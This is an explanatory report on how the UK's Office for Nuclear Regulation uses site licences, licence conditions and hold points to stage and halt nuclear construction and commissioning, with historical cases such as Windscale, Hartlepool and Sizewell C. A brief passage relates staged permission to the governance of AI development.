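# Hold points and regulator consents in UK nuclear construction and commissioning, and what they would look like for AI

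## Who is responsible for safety on a nuclear site, and what a hold point is

A hold point is a stage in the building or testing of a nuclear plant that the company in charge may not pass until a regulator permits it. In Great Britain that regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a public body established by the Energy Act 2013. It took over the work of an earlier inspectorate in 2014. ONR oversees power stations, fuel factories, waste stores and the yards that build and refit nuclear submarines. The UK had nine working power reactors in mid-2025, according to *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report on Compliance with the Convention* (2026), from the government's energy department, DESNZ. Two more were under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, and ONR had licensed a site for another two at Sizewell C in Suffolk.

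### The company that answers for the site

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a nuclear site licence. ONR grants the licence to one named company, called the licensee, for one mapped piece of land. The licensee cannot transfer the licence, which can stay in force from construction to the final clean-up decades later.

The licensee has primary responsibility for safety, and neither ONR's inspections nor the use of contractors reduces it. A licensee that hires others to pour concrete or weld pipes must still employ enough people who can specify the work, understand it and reject it if it is bad. The licensee is liable for injuries caused by a nuclear accident on the site, even if nobody proves it was at fault. Directors whose neglect leads to a safety offence can be prosecuted themselves.

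ONR is strict about having a single company answerable for safety. The developers of Sizewell C applied for a licence in June 2020, and by 2022 ONR had found that they met almost all of its requirements, but it withheld the licence for two reasons. The applicant did not yet have full rights to the land, and, according to ONR's *Sizewell C* page, the shareholders' agreement gave control of key safety and security policies to a holding company instead of the applicant. ONR granted the licence only after the companies had settled both matters.

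Each licence has 36 standard conditions, most of which set a goal without prescribing how to reach it. A typical condition requires the licensee to make and implement "adequate arrangements" for matters such as training or construction. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR's guide for applicants, explains that this lets a licensee fit its arrangements to the hazards of its own site. Nearly identical conditions can therefore apply to a reactor and a waste store. The approach is also consistent with the licensee's legal position, because a company that chose its own methods cannot easily claim that it was only following the regulator's instructions.

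The drawback is that nobody can settle whether a plant is safe enough by checking it against a list of rules. The licensee has to argue that it is, and ONR has to judge the argument. The licensee makes the argument in a safety case, a set of documents showing that a plant or activity can stay within safe limits.

The standard is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A licensee must keep adding safety measures until the next one would take money, time or trouble "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it removes. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021), the previous edition of the guide, explains that in most cases a licensee shows this by following established good practice, without an explicit cost-benefit calculation.

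### A reactor's life in order

The firm that designs a reactor is often not the one that will run it. The designer can ask ONR and the environmental regulators to examine the design before anyone has chosen a site. This process, called Generic Design Assessment (GDA), is voluntary and has three steps in its full form. ONR (2024) gives about 12 months for agreeing what the regulators will look at, about 12 months for the fundamentals of the design, and about 24 months for the detail. A design that passes all three steps receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, and the conclusions generally stay valid for ten years. The regulators test the design against an assumed range of site conditions, so a developer whose site falls outside that range may have to do more analysis or change the design.

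The licence comes next. ONR examines the company and the land as well as the plant. The applicant must show that it has the people and management to run a nuclear site, and that the geology, local hazards such as flooding, and the size of the nearby population are compatible with a reactor. It does not yet have to produce the full safety case for building one. Before ONR grants the licence, contractors may clear the ground and put up non-nuclear buildings, overseen by the ordinary workplace safety regulator.

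The precise starting point of nuclear construction is usually the first pour of structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety. To justify that pour, the licensee needs a site-specific pre-construction safety report. Years of building and installation follow.

Commissioning, the testing that turns a built plant into a working one, starts without nuclear material. In this inactive phase, workers run the pumps, valves and control systems and compare the results with what the designers assumed. Active commissioning involves nuclear material, and the licensee must have emergency arrangements in place before it begins. Fuel arrives on the site and workers load it into the reactor. First criticality follows, when a chain reaction first sustains itself without an outside source of neutrons. The plant then becomes considerably more hazardous, because fresh uranium fuel is only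 mildly radioactive, but a running reactor fills its fuel with the fission products that make a serious accident so dangerous.

After first criticality, the operators raise the power in steps and test the plant at each level until it reaches full output. The safety case grows to include a pre-commissioning report, which supports the tests, and a pre-operational report, which sets out their results, including any unexpected behaviour. Normal operation may then last 60 years or more, with a full safety review typically every ten years, and decommissioning takes decades more.

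### How a hold point differs from other checks

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), its guidance for inspectors, defines a hold point as a point in an activity, a change or a project beyond which the licensee "shall not proceed until released by ONR". The conditions of the site licence give ONR the legal power to insist on this. In its 2026 guide ONR lists the places where it typically does so:

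- the first structural concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety
- commissioning, including the arrival of nuclear fuel
- the start of operation, which for a reactor can mean first criticality
- later changes to the plant that could affect safety

ONR can choose other hold points. At Hinkley Point C, for example, workers also needed ONR's permission before installing each reactor vessel, the heavy steel container for the core (ONR, *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation*, 2026).

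At a hold point, work stops until the licensee has made the case for continuing and the hold point has been released. An inspection takes place while work is going on, and the work continues unless the inspectors find something wrong and act to stop it. Before releasing a hold point, ONR often sends inspectors to check that the licensee is ready.

GDA is further removed from a hold point. It assesses a design on paper and covers no site, so a poor result does not halt work at any site. ONR warned in 2021 that accepting a design does not guarantee a licence or consent to start building. GDA does reduce uncertainty for the vendor and any future licensee. ONR ranks a complete three-step GDA as the route into licensing with the lowest project risk, and it refuses applicants with no design review done or planned.

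A nuclear site licence does not by itself give permission to build, as Sizewell C shows. Its licence took effect on 7 May 2024 and was the first that ONR had issued for a new site since Hinkley Point C's in 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear site licence issued for UK's Sizewell C*. ONR said in its announcement that the licence "does not permit the start of nuclear-related construction on the site". The licence did allow ONR to require Sizewell C Ltd to ask permission before starting that construction, and again at later key stages up to commercial operation and beyond.

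ONR prefers this order of events. It sees an advantage in licensing a site as early as possible, because the company then develops its plans under the licence conditions and ONR already has its powers over the site. A licensee can also work on a site for a long time before it starts the reactor buildings. At Sizewell C, earthworks were under way when the licence was granted. *The secret purpose of Sizewell C* (Brown, 2026) reported that in October 2026 workers there were digging a mile-long loop of trench, 50 metres deep, for an underground wall to keep groundwater out. The engineers expected to pump the enclosed ground dry and cap it with concrete around 2029.

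### Why hold work that carries no radiation risk

Some of these holds fall years before any nuclear fuel reaches the site. A newly poured foundation slab cannot expose anyone to radiation, so it is fair to ask why a nuclear regulator should stop the pour.

ONR is concerned with what the slab makes impossible later. Under its permissioning guidance, inspectors can hold construction, installation and inactive commissioning even if they pose no immediate nuclear hazard, to prevent "the foreclosure of options". If a wall is too weak or a room too small, the best time to find out is before the concrete sets.

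For example, ONR placed a hold on a new hall at BAE Systems' submarine yard in Barrow before the first structural concrete was poured. In the hall, called D58, workers would lift the power module, the part that contains the reactor, into each of the Royal Navy's Dreadnought submarines. ONR's *Agreement to commence SRP Activities held by BAESML Phase Hold Point PBC-D58-3* (2020) states that the building would contain no nuclear safety hazard until its first nuclear use. The inspectors were looking ahead to that use. If a crane dropped the module, or the building fell on it, the impact might throw out the control rods or bend the fuel out of shape, and if enough water then got in, an uncontrolled chain reaction could start. The structure had to withstand such events, and the pour would begin to fix its design, including the internal layout, the fire barriers, the crane supports and how much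 room people had to work in and to get out.

ONR therefore had specialists produce six assessments of the unbuilt building, covering areas such as civil engineering, internal hazards and human factors. For this decision, ONR considered only whether pouring the concrete would rule out a safer design, not the ordinary dangers of the building work.

A second reason is financial and follows from the ALARP test. Suppose a wall ought to be thicker. On the drawing, the change takes an engineer a few days, and ALARP clearly requires it. Once the wall is standing, with a crane and pipework fixed to it, the same change means demolition and perhaps a year's delay. The licensee can now argue, perhaps correctly, that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so ALARP no longer requires the change. The wall is as weak as it was on the drawing, and the change is expensive only because the licensee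 has already built it. ONR's guidance lists heading off "reverse" risk arguments as one purpose of early holds. It does not explain the phrase, but ONR probably means this kind of argument.

On a large project the pressure could be very great. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by the MPs who examine public spending, gives an estimated construction cost of £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion and an expected date of 2039 for full operation. A regulator that first raised a serious objection when the fuel arrived would be asking the owners to leave most of that investment idle while they rebuilt. It would have the legal power to do so, but would be in a much weaker position than before any concrete was poured.

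Early holds are difficult because inspectors have to judge an unfinished design. At Barrow, the company's interim safety case left out the main crane, and many of the inspectors' findings came from the immaturity of the design. ONR could accept this because pouring the concrete closed off only the options that depended on the main building, and ONR kept a separate permission for the crane. It released the hold in August 2020, with some of the work to justify the structure still outstanding, because it had found no significant shortfall and judged that refusing would be disproportionate. A hold at first concrete can protect only the choices that the concrete would remove, so a project of any size needs later holds too.

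People concerned with AI are interested in staged permission for two reasons. AI developers also work in steps, from training a model to testing it, using it inside the company and releasing it, and nobody can reliably undo some of those steps, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. They hope an outside authority could stop a project before it becomes dangerous and before the money already spent becomes a reason to continue.

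## 1957 to the 1990s: how the licence gained its stopping powers

### From the Windscale fire to the first licences

Britain had no nuclear site licences in October 1957, when a reactor core caught fire at Windscale Works in north-west England. The reactor made plutonium for the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), a public body that then did most of the country's nuclear work. The fire released significant quantities of radioactive material over two days. Sir William Penney led an inquiry that interviewed 37 people at the site for its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

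At the time, the safety of reactors outside the UKAEA depended mainly on its advice. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state-owned utility for England and Wales, was building nuclear power stations whose designers had consulted the UKAEA's health and safety branch. The code of practice for running them was still unfinished in April 1958, according to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament.

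By then the government had decided it needed firmer control. In a parliamentary answer on 10 February 1958, four months after the fire, it promised licensing and inspection for all reactors on land outside the UKAEA (Hansard, 1958). Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act in 1959. The Act required anyone it covered to have a licence from the Minister of Power to build or operate a reactor. A new body, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), advised the minister and checked that operators kept to their licences.

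Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* attributes both the Act and the inspectorate to the fire. The timing supports this, but ministers also had the new power stations in mind when they presented the bill.

Windscale stayed outside the system because the Act exempted the UKAEA. Reginald Maudling, who introduced the bill in the Commons, argued that the UKAEA's people "know most about this thing". He thought no safety organisation could supervise experimental reactors without knowing as much as the experimenters (Hansard, 1959). Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, had already told the Lords that covering the UKAEA would either require a much larger inspectorate or hamper the UKAEA's work. The prime minister was to direct the UKAEA to follow the licensing codes as far as practicable.

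The argument had some force when so few people elsewhere had run a reactor. But the exemption also meant that no outside inspector had the power to stop work at the UKAEA, whose reactor had burned. Fuel processing came under the Act around 1970, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the rest of the UKAEA followed only in the 1990s.

Some politicians thought the law premature. Lord Wilmot, speaking for the opposition, asked why the government was legislating "long before we really know what the Bill ought to contain" (Hansard, 1958). In the Commons, Sir Frank Soskice, also in opposition, doubted that anyone could yet foresee all the risks but saw no reason not to begin. The Act dealt with this uncertainty by leaving almost all technical rules to the conditions that the minister would attach to each licence and could change as knowledge improved.

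### Section 4: the duty to attach conditions

The bill originally made the conditions optional, saying that the minister "may" attach such conditions as he thought fit (Hansard, 1958). The Commons changed the wording, and Lord Mills explained that the minister would now have "an obligation, and not merely a discretion" (Hansard, 1959). The amendment also extended the conditions to cover accidents and emergencies as well as normal running.

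The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* (1965) replaced the earlier law, and the duty to attach conditions to a licence became its section 4. In 1993 that section still had the 1959 wording. The current text, which follows *Grant and variation of nuclear site licences*, is more modern but has the same effect. When the regulator grants a licence, it must attach the conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", and it may add, vary or revoke conditions at any later time.

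The conditions can cover the design, siting, construction, installation, operation, modification and maintenance of any plant on the site. The regulator must exercise these powers in writing. It must also consider representations from trade unions and other organisations that represent people with duties on the site.

Stages, hold points and consents are all in the licence conditions, which the regulator writes, and not in section 4 itself. The regulator can therefore create a new way of stopping work, or repair a faulty one, without a new Act of Parliament. This gives an unelected body a great deal of discretion, and the main limit in section 4 is that the conditions must serve safety.

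That power passed in the mid-1970s from ministers to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator, which also took over the NII. The Energy Act 2013 then created ONR in its present form and gave it HSE's nuclear functions, including this power. According to Part 3 of the Act's explanatory notes, ONR is not a Crown body and its staff are not civil servants. Ministers appoint most of the non-executive members of its board, but only ONR's own staff and inspectors can take regulatory decisions in particular cases.

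### A costly stop at Hartlepool, and a standard set of conditions

The industry saw the value of raising objections early only after the NII stopped a major project. In the early 1970s, the NII halted construction of reactors at Hartlepool, on the north-east coast, because one of its inspectors was unhappy with the boiler design. The redesign and modifications took nearly 18 months and cost the CEGB a great deal.

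The CEGB now feared that inspectors would demand more changes late in construction. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this concern led to the first pre-construction safety reports, the forerunners of today's. The account comes from a talk by Laurence Williams, then the chief inspector, at the NII's anniversary conference, so it may be slightly biased in the inspectorate's favour. The case is still good evidence for early holds, because the NII was able to stop the work at Hartlepool only after the boilers had become very expensive to change.

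The conditions had become standard by the mid-1990s at the latest, though the exact date is uncertain. In May 1995 a minister told the Commons that an HSE booklet for applicants set out "the current conditions attached to a licence", which implies a common set for all sites. His answer also shows that HSE had issued the licences for most of the listed power station sites on 1 March 1990 (Hansard, 1995).

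That would have been a good time to introduce common conditions, but it does not prove that HSE did so. The government was privatising the electricity industry that year, and because a licence is not transferable, any new company that took over a station would have needed a new licence anyway.

### The six primary powers

ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces all 36 licence conditions for inspectors to use, and uses colours to mark the words that give ONR a power. These six powers are called primary powers because they come directly from conditions attached under the Act. Licensees' own procedures can give ONR further "derived powers", which have no direct statutory force.

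| Primary power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Names something to which a requirement will then apply | Under LC 19(4), ONR names a stage of construction that will need its consent |
| Consent | Permits something that a condition otherwise forbids | Under LC 3(5), the licensee needs consent to transfer the freehold of the site |
| Approval | Accepts a document or procedure, which the licensee may not then alter without further approval | Under LC 13(2), ONR approves the terms of reference of the licensee's nuclear safety committee |
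| Direction | Orders the licensee to do something or to stop | Under LC 15(4), ONR can order a new review of safety |
| Agreement | Allows an exception to a requirement | Under LC 28(7), ONR can allow a longer interval between maintenance checks |
| Notification | Tells the licensee something that creates a duty to act | Under LC 12(5), the licensee must stop using an authorised supervisor whom ONR considers unfit |

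When ONR approves a procedure, the licensee has to keep to that version of it, whereas ONR's consent to a piece of work allows the licensee to begin.

Under LC 1(2), every use of these powers must be in writing, so an inspector's informal agreement at a site meeting is neither a consent nor an order. LC 6 requires the licensee to keep each consent, approval and direction for 30 years, unless ONR approves a different period, so an inspector should still be able to find out decades later who permitted what.

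### How LC 19(4) stops a stage of construction

LC 19 applies when a licensee proposes to build or install new plant "which may affect safety". ONR interprets this phrase broadly. Its guide for inspectors, *LC19* (2021), applies the phrase even to equipment that has no direct bearing on safety but could affect it by failing.

The licensee must make arrangements to control the work, and "where appropriate" these must divide it into stages. The licensee is therefore the first to decide where each stage ends.

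The arrangements must also require documents that justify the safety of the work, which the licensee draws from its safety case. ONR expects the safety case to be mature enough to cover each stage before that stage starts. On a complicated project, the licensee may have to divide the safety case further, for example into the buildings and the equipment inside them.

ONR then decides whether to impose a hold. If it does, it specifies the stage in writing, after which the licensee may not begin that stage without ONR's consent. The wording covers the start of construction and each later move "from one stage to the next".

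Only a formal written consent can release the hold, so the licensee cannot proceed just because it has completed its paperwork or ONR has not replied. ONR therefore expects the construction programme to allow time for the regulator's assessment as well as the licensee's internal reviews.

The hold also lets ONR examine more than LC 19 would otherwise require. According to the guide, LC 19 is meant to ensure that a plant is built as designed. It does not directly test whether the design is good. Once ONR has specified a stage, however, it may assess the safety case before deciding whether to consent.

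A construction stage needs consent under LC 19(4) only if ONR specifies it, and ONR may specify every stage or only a few. The licensee can begin any other stage on its own authority, although it must still follow its safety case and its arrangements. By contrast, the licensee always needs consent to transfer the freehold.

This spares ONR from having to formally approve every minor job on the site. But ONR has to know about a stage, and recognise its importance, before the licensee reaches it. A licensee that divided its project badly could leave a crucial step in the middle of a long stage, where there is no hold.

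ONR can guard against this by requiring the licensee to submit the arrangements for approval under LC 19(2), after which the licensee cannot change them without ONR's agreement. If ONR notices the problem only after work has begun, it can order the work to stop.

### Design changes, working plants and decommissioning

LC 20 controls changes to a plant under construction, because consent to build would give little protection if the licensee could freely change the design afterwards. The licensee must classify each change by its importance to safety and, where appropriate, divide it into stages. Under LC 20(4), ONR can specify a stage, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to begin it.

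LC 22(4) has almost the same wording for existing plants. It covers experiments as well as modifications. LC 1 defines experiments as tests or non-routine activities outside commissioning and regular maintenance. The definition of a modification includes repairs and even changes to the safety case, so the condition applies even when a licensee leaves the machinery alone and rewrites only the argument for its safety.

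A repair at the Wylfa power station in Wales shows how inspectors can use staged control on an old plant. According to the UK's second report under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, the operator, BNFL Magnox, found signs of defects in the welds of one reactor's superheater headers, which are part of the steam system, during a planned shutdown in April 2000. It shut the other reactor and found the same signs there.

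The defects appeared to date from the original welding, and there was no evidence that they had grown. The operator proposed to show by analysis that the headers were sound, and to fit external restraints in case a weld failed anyway. HSE accepted the strategy in principle and then controlled the work through a series of hold points. Both reactors stayed shut until the operator had finished the work to HSE's satisfaction.

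LC 35(5) repeats the pattern for decommissioning, and LC 21 for commissioning. LC 4(5) uses the same mechanism at a single moment, when nuclear material first arrives for a new installation, and LC 30(3) does so at the restart after a periodic shutdown.

Decommissioning also exposes a weakness of holds, which put pressure only on a licensee that wants to go ahead. Jim Furness, another speaker at the 1999 anniversary conference, pointed out that refusing consent to start a reactor has little effect once its owner has shut it for good. The danger then may be that the owner does too little. LC 35(6) partly addresses this by allowing ONR to order a licensee to begin decommissioning where that appears to be in the interests of safety.

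### Orders to halt work already under way

ONR also has to be able to stop work that is already going on, and for this the conditions give it powers of direction:

- LC 19(5) covers the construction or installation of a plant.
- LC 22(5) covers a modification or experiment on an existing plant.
- LC 31 covers any plant, operation or process on the site.
- LC 35(7) covers decommissioning.
- LC 36(6) covers a change to the licensee's organisation or resources.

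In each case the licensee needs ONR's consent before it can restart, so the order leaves it in the same position as a hold point does.

Unlike a hold, an order comes only if an inspector notices the problem and ONR is willing to interrupt a project with people and machinery on site. That can be very expensive, as it was at Hartlepool. But the wording makes it easy for ONR to act. LC 19(5), for example, applies "if so directed by ONR", and ONR does not first have to show that the licensee has broken a rule.

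LC 31 has the widest reach. ONR sets the period within which the licensee must shut down, presumably because some processes cannot stop safely at once. The condition also fills a gap in LC 20 and LC 21, which do not let ONR order a halt. If a commissioning test went wrong and the licensee refused to stop, ONR could use LC 31.

The regulator used its flexibility under section 4 to add LC 36, on organisational change, after the main set of conditions. It was responding to nuclear companies that, by the late 1990s, were cutting staff and giving more safety-related work to contractors. LC 36 requires a licensee to treat a reorganisation somewhat like a change to a plant, by classifying it by its importance to safety and documenting why it is safe.

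In 1999 HSE audited the two licensees owned by British Energy, the company that had taken over the newer power stations at privatisation. According to the UK's convention report, HSE found no significant short-term problems but concluded that the licensees should stop cutting jobs until they could show they had enough people for the expected workload. It also wanted them to investigate why staff were working such long hours. The licensees accepted the main findings and produced a plan to deal with 103 detailed recommendations.

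LC 36 is still weaker than the construction conditions in one respect. Under it, ONR can halt a reorganisation but cannot specify in advance a stage that needs ONR's consent to start.

### Withdrawing a consent, and the penalty for ignoring one

Under LC 1(3), ONR may modify, revise or withdraw all or part of a consent, approval or direction. The condition names only those three powers, but according to legal advice recorded in ONR's permissioning guidance, the same applies to all six. On that advice, ONR can also withdraw a specification and so remove the need for consent. Under the guidance, inspectors should process such a change in much the same way as the original decision. If they change only part of a document, the new document must identify which part of the old one remains in force.

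The effect of ONR withdrawing its consent halfway through a stage is less clear. LC 19(4) forbids the licensee to start construction, or to move on to the next stage, without consent. A licensee in the middle of a stage is arguably doing neither. ONR could avoid the argument by ordering a halt under LC 19(5), which plainly covers work in progress.

Breaking a licence condition is a crime under section 4 of the 1965 Act. The licensee is guilty, and so is any person with duties on the site who committed the breach. In England, Wales and Scotland, the maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both after trial on indictment, the procedure for serious cases. If a site manager started to pour concrete at a specified stage without consent, both the company and the manager could be prosecuted, even if the concrete had no defects and no accident followed.

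ONR can also revoke a licence at any time, but that would be a poor way to control a dangerous site. The radioactive material would remain, and the former operator would still be responsible for it. ONR could still give directions to prevent harm, but it would lose the detailed powers in the licence conditions. In its 2026 licensing guide, ONR discourages removing a licence while that responsibility continues, because directions alone would give it "reduced and less flexible regulatory control".

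## How inspectors set and release a hold point today

### Powers that the licensee lends to ONR

ONR could control every important step on a nuclear site with the six primary powers in the licence conditions, but it often relies on derived powers, which come from the licensee's own procedures.

Derived powers are possible because most licence conditions let the licensee decide how to comply. LC 22, for example, requires adequate arrangements for controlling modifications and experiments. A licensee can commit in those arrangements to wait for ONR's agreement before starting certain kinds of work. According to ONR's permissioning guidance, inspectors use such commitments under LCs 19 to 22, 35 and 36, which cover construction, commissioning, modifications, decommissioning and changes to the organisation.

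Sellafield Ltd, which runs the large nuclear site in Cumbria, asked for ONR's agreement when it wanted to send divers into a fuel storage pond. Its own LC 22 arrangements required it to ask, according to ONR's *Agreement to commence the Pile Fuel Storage Pond (PFSP) Diving Pilot* (2023).

ONR prefers derived powers for much of its work because primary powers are rigid and take up a lot of staff time. ONR's *Withdrawal of formal permissioning of Site Emergency Plans* (2025) gives an example. The old inspectorate had required licensees to submit their main emergency plans for approval under LC 11, and a licensee then needed a new approval for any change to its plan, even on a former reactor site that no longer held a significant amount of used fuel. Even for a minor change, each approval typically occupied a site inspector, at least one specialist and a senior reviewer, and a director had to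 sign it.

ONR decided this was disproportionate and withdrew the approvals for more than a dozen sites. The licensees must still have adequate emergency arrangements, and ONR continues to inspect them and watch the exercises. It can bring back the requirement by issuing a new specification. ONR's usual policy is to reserve primary powers for activities with "significant risk, novelty, and complexity".

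Derived powers are also easier to adapt, because a licensee can revise them, after consulting ONR, as circumstances on the site change. ONR believes this encourages licensees to regulate themselves.

The practice is older than ONR, but it is unclear when it began. *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, an undated HSE guide, says that licensees had "in many cases" already written such powers into their arrangements. The companies named in the guide suggest that it dates from about 2009 to 2011. The practice in its present form probably does not go back much before 1990, because it depends on conditions that require licensees to make their own arrangements, and ONR said in 2021 that the standard set of licence conditions was approximately 30 years old.

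### From a consent to a line in the minutes

The most formal way to release a hold point is a consent under a primary power. ONR must use one if a licence condition always requires consent or if ONR has already specified the stage. For most other stages of construction, commissioning or modification, inspectors can choose whether to use one. On new sites, ONR expects to use a mixture of primary and derived powers. At Hinkley Point C, it used different forms of permission for two identical reactor vessels.

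A consent needs a more senior signature than a derived permission. *Scheme of delegation* (Howard, 2024) listed who at ONR may take which decisions. The senior director of regulation was responsible for consents, approvals and directions, and could delegate them to another director. Superintending inspectors, senior inspectors who rank below directors, could exercise derived powers. They could also issue consents and directions during a nuclear emergency, presumably because there might be no time to find a director.

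Under derived powers, ONR often still issues a licence instrument, the same type of formal document as it uses for a consent. There are four kinds:

- An agreement lets the licensee start an activity after ONR has assessed the safety justification. ONR uses this kind most often.
- An acknowledgement confirms that ONR has received a proposal, which implies that the licensee can proceed.
- A specification names an activity that will need ONR's agreement, or adds further hold points to a proposal. ONR can use it to step in when the licensee's procedures would otherwise have let the work go ahead.
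- A notification confirms that ONR has received a safety case and can also state what ONR will do next. If ONR intends no formal action, the licensee may proceed. If ONR intends to assess the safety case, the work must wait until ONR is content.

Some of these names are also used for primary powers, which can be confusing. An agreement under a primary power allows an exception to a requirement, but one under a derived power usually just allows a job to begin.

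For less significant work, ONR can set and release a hold without a licence instrument. It calls this enhanced implementation management and control (EIM&C). The release may be an email, an ordinary letter, an entry in an ONR report or the minutes of a meeting between ONR and the licensee. The licensee's arrangements should establish in advance which of these counts as a release, so that nobody mistakes an informal remark for permission. The inspector must still justify the decision in a short internal record, and a more senior colleague has to accept it.

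ONR also uses EIM&C to follow up a larger permission. It may issue a licence instrument to let a project start, then set lighter holds during the work to check that the licensee is controlling it as its procedures require.

The lightest option is for ONR to receive the licensee's safety papers for information only. An inspector tells the licensee, normally by email, that ONR will take no formal action. ONR knows about the work but does not hold it, and the licensee goes ahead under its own arrangements.

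### If a licensee ignores a derived hold

Ignoring a primary power is an offence, but derived powers have "no statutory basis", in ONR's words. They are only working-level administrative arrangements, whether made by email or in a formal agreement signed by a superintending inspector.

If a licensee promised to wait for ONR's agreement before modifying a plant and then started without it, ONR would consider using its primary powers. For example, it could order the licensee to stop under LC 22(5), which would replace the derived hold with a primary one. ONR could also take other enforcement action in proportion to the danger. The licensee might also have committed an offence, since LC 22 requires it to implement its arrangements as well as make them.

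A licensee would gain little by deleting the derived holds from its procedures. ONR says that its derived powers, which the licensee grants through those procedures, do not limit its primary powers or prevent it from using them. ONR could therefore specify the same stages under the licence conditions, and the licensee would then face a slower and stricter version of the same control. ONR can also approve the arrangements, which prevents the licensee from changing them without ONR's agreement.

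This reply is convincing for work that ONR knows is important. The greater weakness is that licensees grade their own proposals by importance to safety. They can usually carry out work in the lowest grade without specific intervention by ONR. A licensee could grade a change too low, or divide a serious project into several changes that each look minor. Low-risk preparatory work could also rule out safer options later.

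ONR therefore advises that licensees' procedures should let it call in work of any grade. It also suggests that inspectors occasionally sample how a licensee has graded minor work on large projects, though a sample could still miss a grading mistake. Using primary powers more often would not help, because ONR can only specify a stage it knows about.

Derived powers probably work because both sides know ONR can fall back on its primary powers. Without those primary powers, a derived hold would depend entirely on the licensee's goodwill.

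### Choosing the hold points

The licensee is normally the first to propose hold points. On a site with several facilities, it should keep a schedule of candidate hold points, with target dates for submitting the documents and releasing each hold, and the name of the person accountable for each activity. A large project may have its own strategy document or diagram. The licensee and ONR discuss these at regular meetings, where ONR can accept the candidates or ask for something different.

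For each activity, the lead inspector decides whether ONR needs to hold the work and, if so, how formally. The inspector considers how hazardous, complex and novel the work is, how large the safety margins are, and what the equipment can do. The inspector also considers the effect on important safety systems, how far safety depends on people acting correctly, and the licensee's past record. ONR's list of these factors has no weights or scores, so two inspectors could reasonably disagree about the same proposal.

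Some holds involve more than one authority. The environment agencies or the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees the military programme, may have an interest in the work. Many licensees also have an internal regulator, a team of their own staff who review safety independently of the project. The licensee's procedures should identify in advance any hold that must involve one of these bodies as well as ONR.

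### Talking early, but not too early

Inspectors start talking to the licensee before the formal request arrives. ONR calls this early engagement. The inspectors need to understand the activity, its hazards and the evidence the licensee is preparing, partly so they can decide which specialists to involve. For a large or complex project, the specialists may walk round the site or watch trials of the equipment elsewhere.

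Early advice is especially useful if the licensee seems likely to close off safer options or depart from established good practice, plans to try something novel, or has not properly compared the alternatives.

But ONR also warns inspectors against engaging too early, too often or routinely in large numbers. Meetings can distract the licensee's staff and lead them to assume wrongly that ONR has accepted an immature draft. They can also distort the licensee's internal reviews, because a project team that already knows what the inspectors think has less reason to listen to its own critics. ONR is also less independent if it later has to judge a safety case it helped to shape. It therefore tells inspectors to avoid unfocused meetings and to agree beforehand what each one should achieve.

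ONR's main safeguard is that the licensee should submit its safety case only after its final internal committee has approved it. That committee is often the nuclear safety committee, which LC 13 requires every licensee to have. Before formal work begins, the lead inspector should check that this internal review is complete and that the licensee has responded to any advice it received.

If time is critical, ONR may accept a mature draft, such as the version sent to the nuclear safety committee, so that inspectors can become familiar with it. They should not give formal feedback until the final version arrives. ONR does not want accepting drafts to become normal, partly because inspectors can waste time on text the licensee later rewrites.

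ONR typically advises licensees to allow three months for permissioning. This is a planning figure, not a legal deadline, and the actual time depends on the scope of the request and the quality of the submission. ONR expects licensees to submit early enough to keep ONR's assessment off the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. A licensee that submitted a poor safety case just before a concrete pour would have to bear the delay.

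### Assessing a sample and writing the report

ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) describes targeted sampling, in which inspectors choose which parts of a safety case to examine according to the risk. Specialists look at the parts within their own field, such as civil engineering or criticality (the danger of an accidental chain reaction), and advise the lead inspector. The licensee is still responsible for the parts that no inspector has read.

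Inspectors may need a smaller sample at later hold points. At a Sellafield plant for retrieving waste, ONR had already examined the engineering and the main hazards at earlier hold points, so at a later one it concentrated on what had changed since then, human factors and an open question about the operating rule for oxygen. It also inspected the company's readiness to put the safety case into practice, including the emergency response. This approach avoids repeating work, but an error missed at an early hold point is less likely to be found at a later one.

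A readiness inspection of this kind usually supplements the specialists' assessment of the documents, but for an EIM&C hold it may be the only check. ONR considers relying on the inspection alone suitable if, for example, the activity closely resembles earlier ones it has permitted, or if safety depends mainly on operators following procedures.

The lead inspector sometimes releases a hold point before every related problem is solved. In a Sellafield case that ONR (2022) reported, the company had completed only some of ten actions that ONR was tracking, but the inspector was confident that it would deal with the rest satisfactorily and on schedule. Such a judgement depends heavily on the licensee's record, because ONR loses some leverage once it releases the hold.

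When ONR makes a decision by licence instrument, the lead inspector justifies it in a project assessment report. The report sets out the permission requested, ONR's assessment of it, any outstanding matters, and a recommendation. The lead inspector must also consider advice from the licensee's safety committees and the views of other regulators. For the emergency plans, no licensee had made a request, and ONR used the report to justify giving up some of its control.

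A more senior inspector then reviews the report and decides whether to accept it. An independent inspector has to check that the decision has a sound technical and legal basis, and that the instrument cites the right licence condition and the right documents. The clerical checks matter because the instrument defines what the licensee may do. A wrong reference could lead ONR to permit a version of the work that nobody had assessed.

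### The procedure for contentious decisions

In exceptional cases, ONR can add a step it calls the enhanced decision-making process. This is meant for decisions that are likely to attract media coverage or a serious challenge from the licensee, or that depend heavily on wider strategic considerations. It can also apply when ONR may have to accept a temporary increase in risk to achieve a long-term reduction. Removing waste from an old, deteriorating store might be an example, since the work could disturb material that would be safer elsewhere.

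The senior inspector responsible for the decision or the director of the division can start the process at any time before the senior inspector signs the project assessment report. The normal assessment continues unchanged. When ready to accept the report, the senior inspector sends it unsigned to several consultees, typically including another superintending inspector and an independent inspector chosen with the director's agreement.

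Each consultee must state in writing whether they support the decision, normally within five working days. To avoid "group-think", consultees must not discuss the case or share their answers until all have replied. Otherwise, a confident or senior colleague could sway the others.

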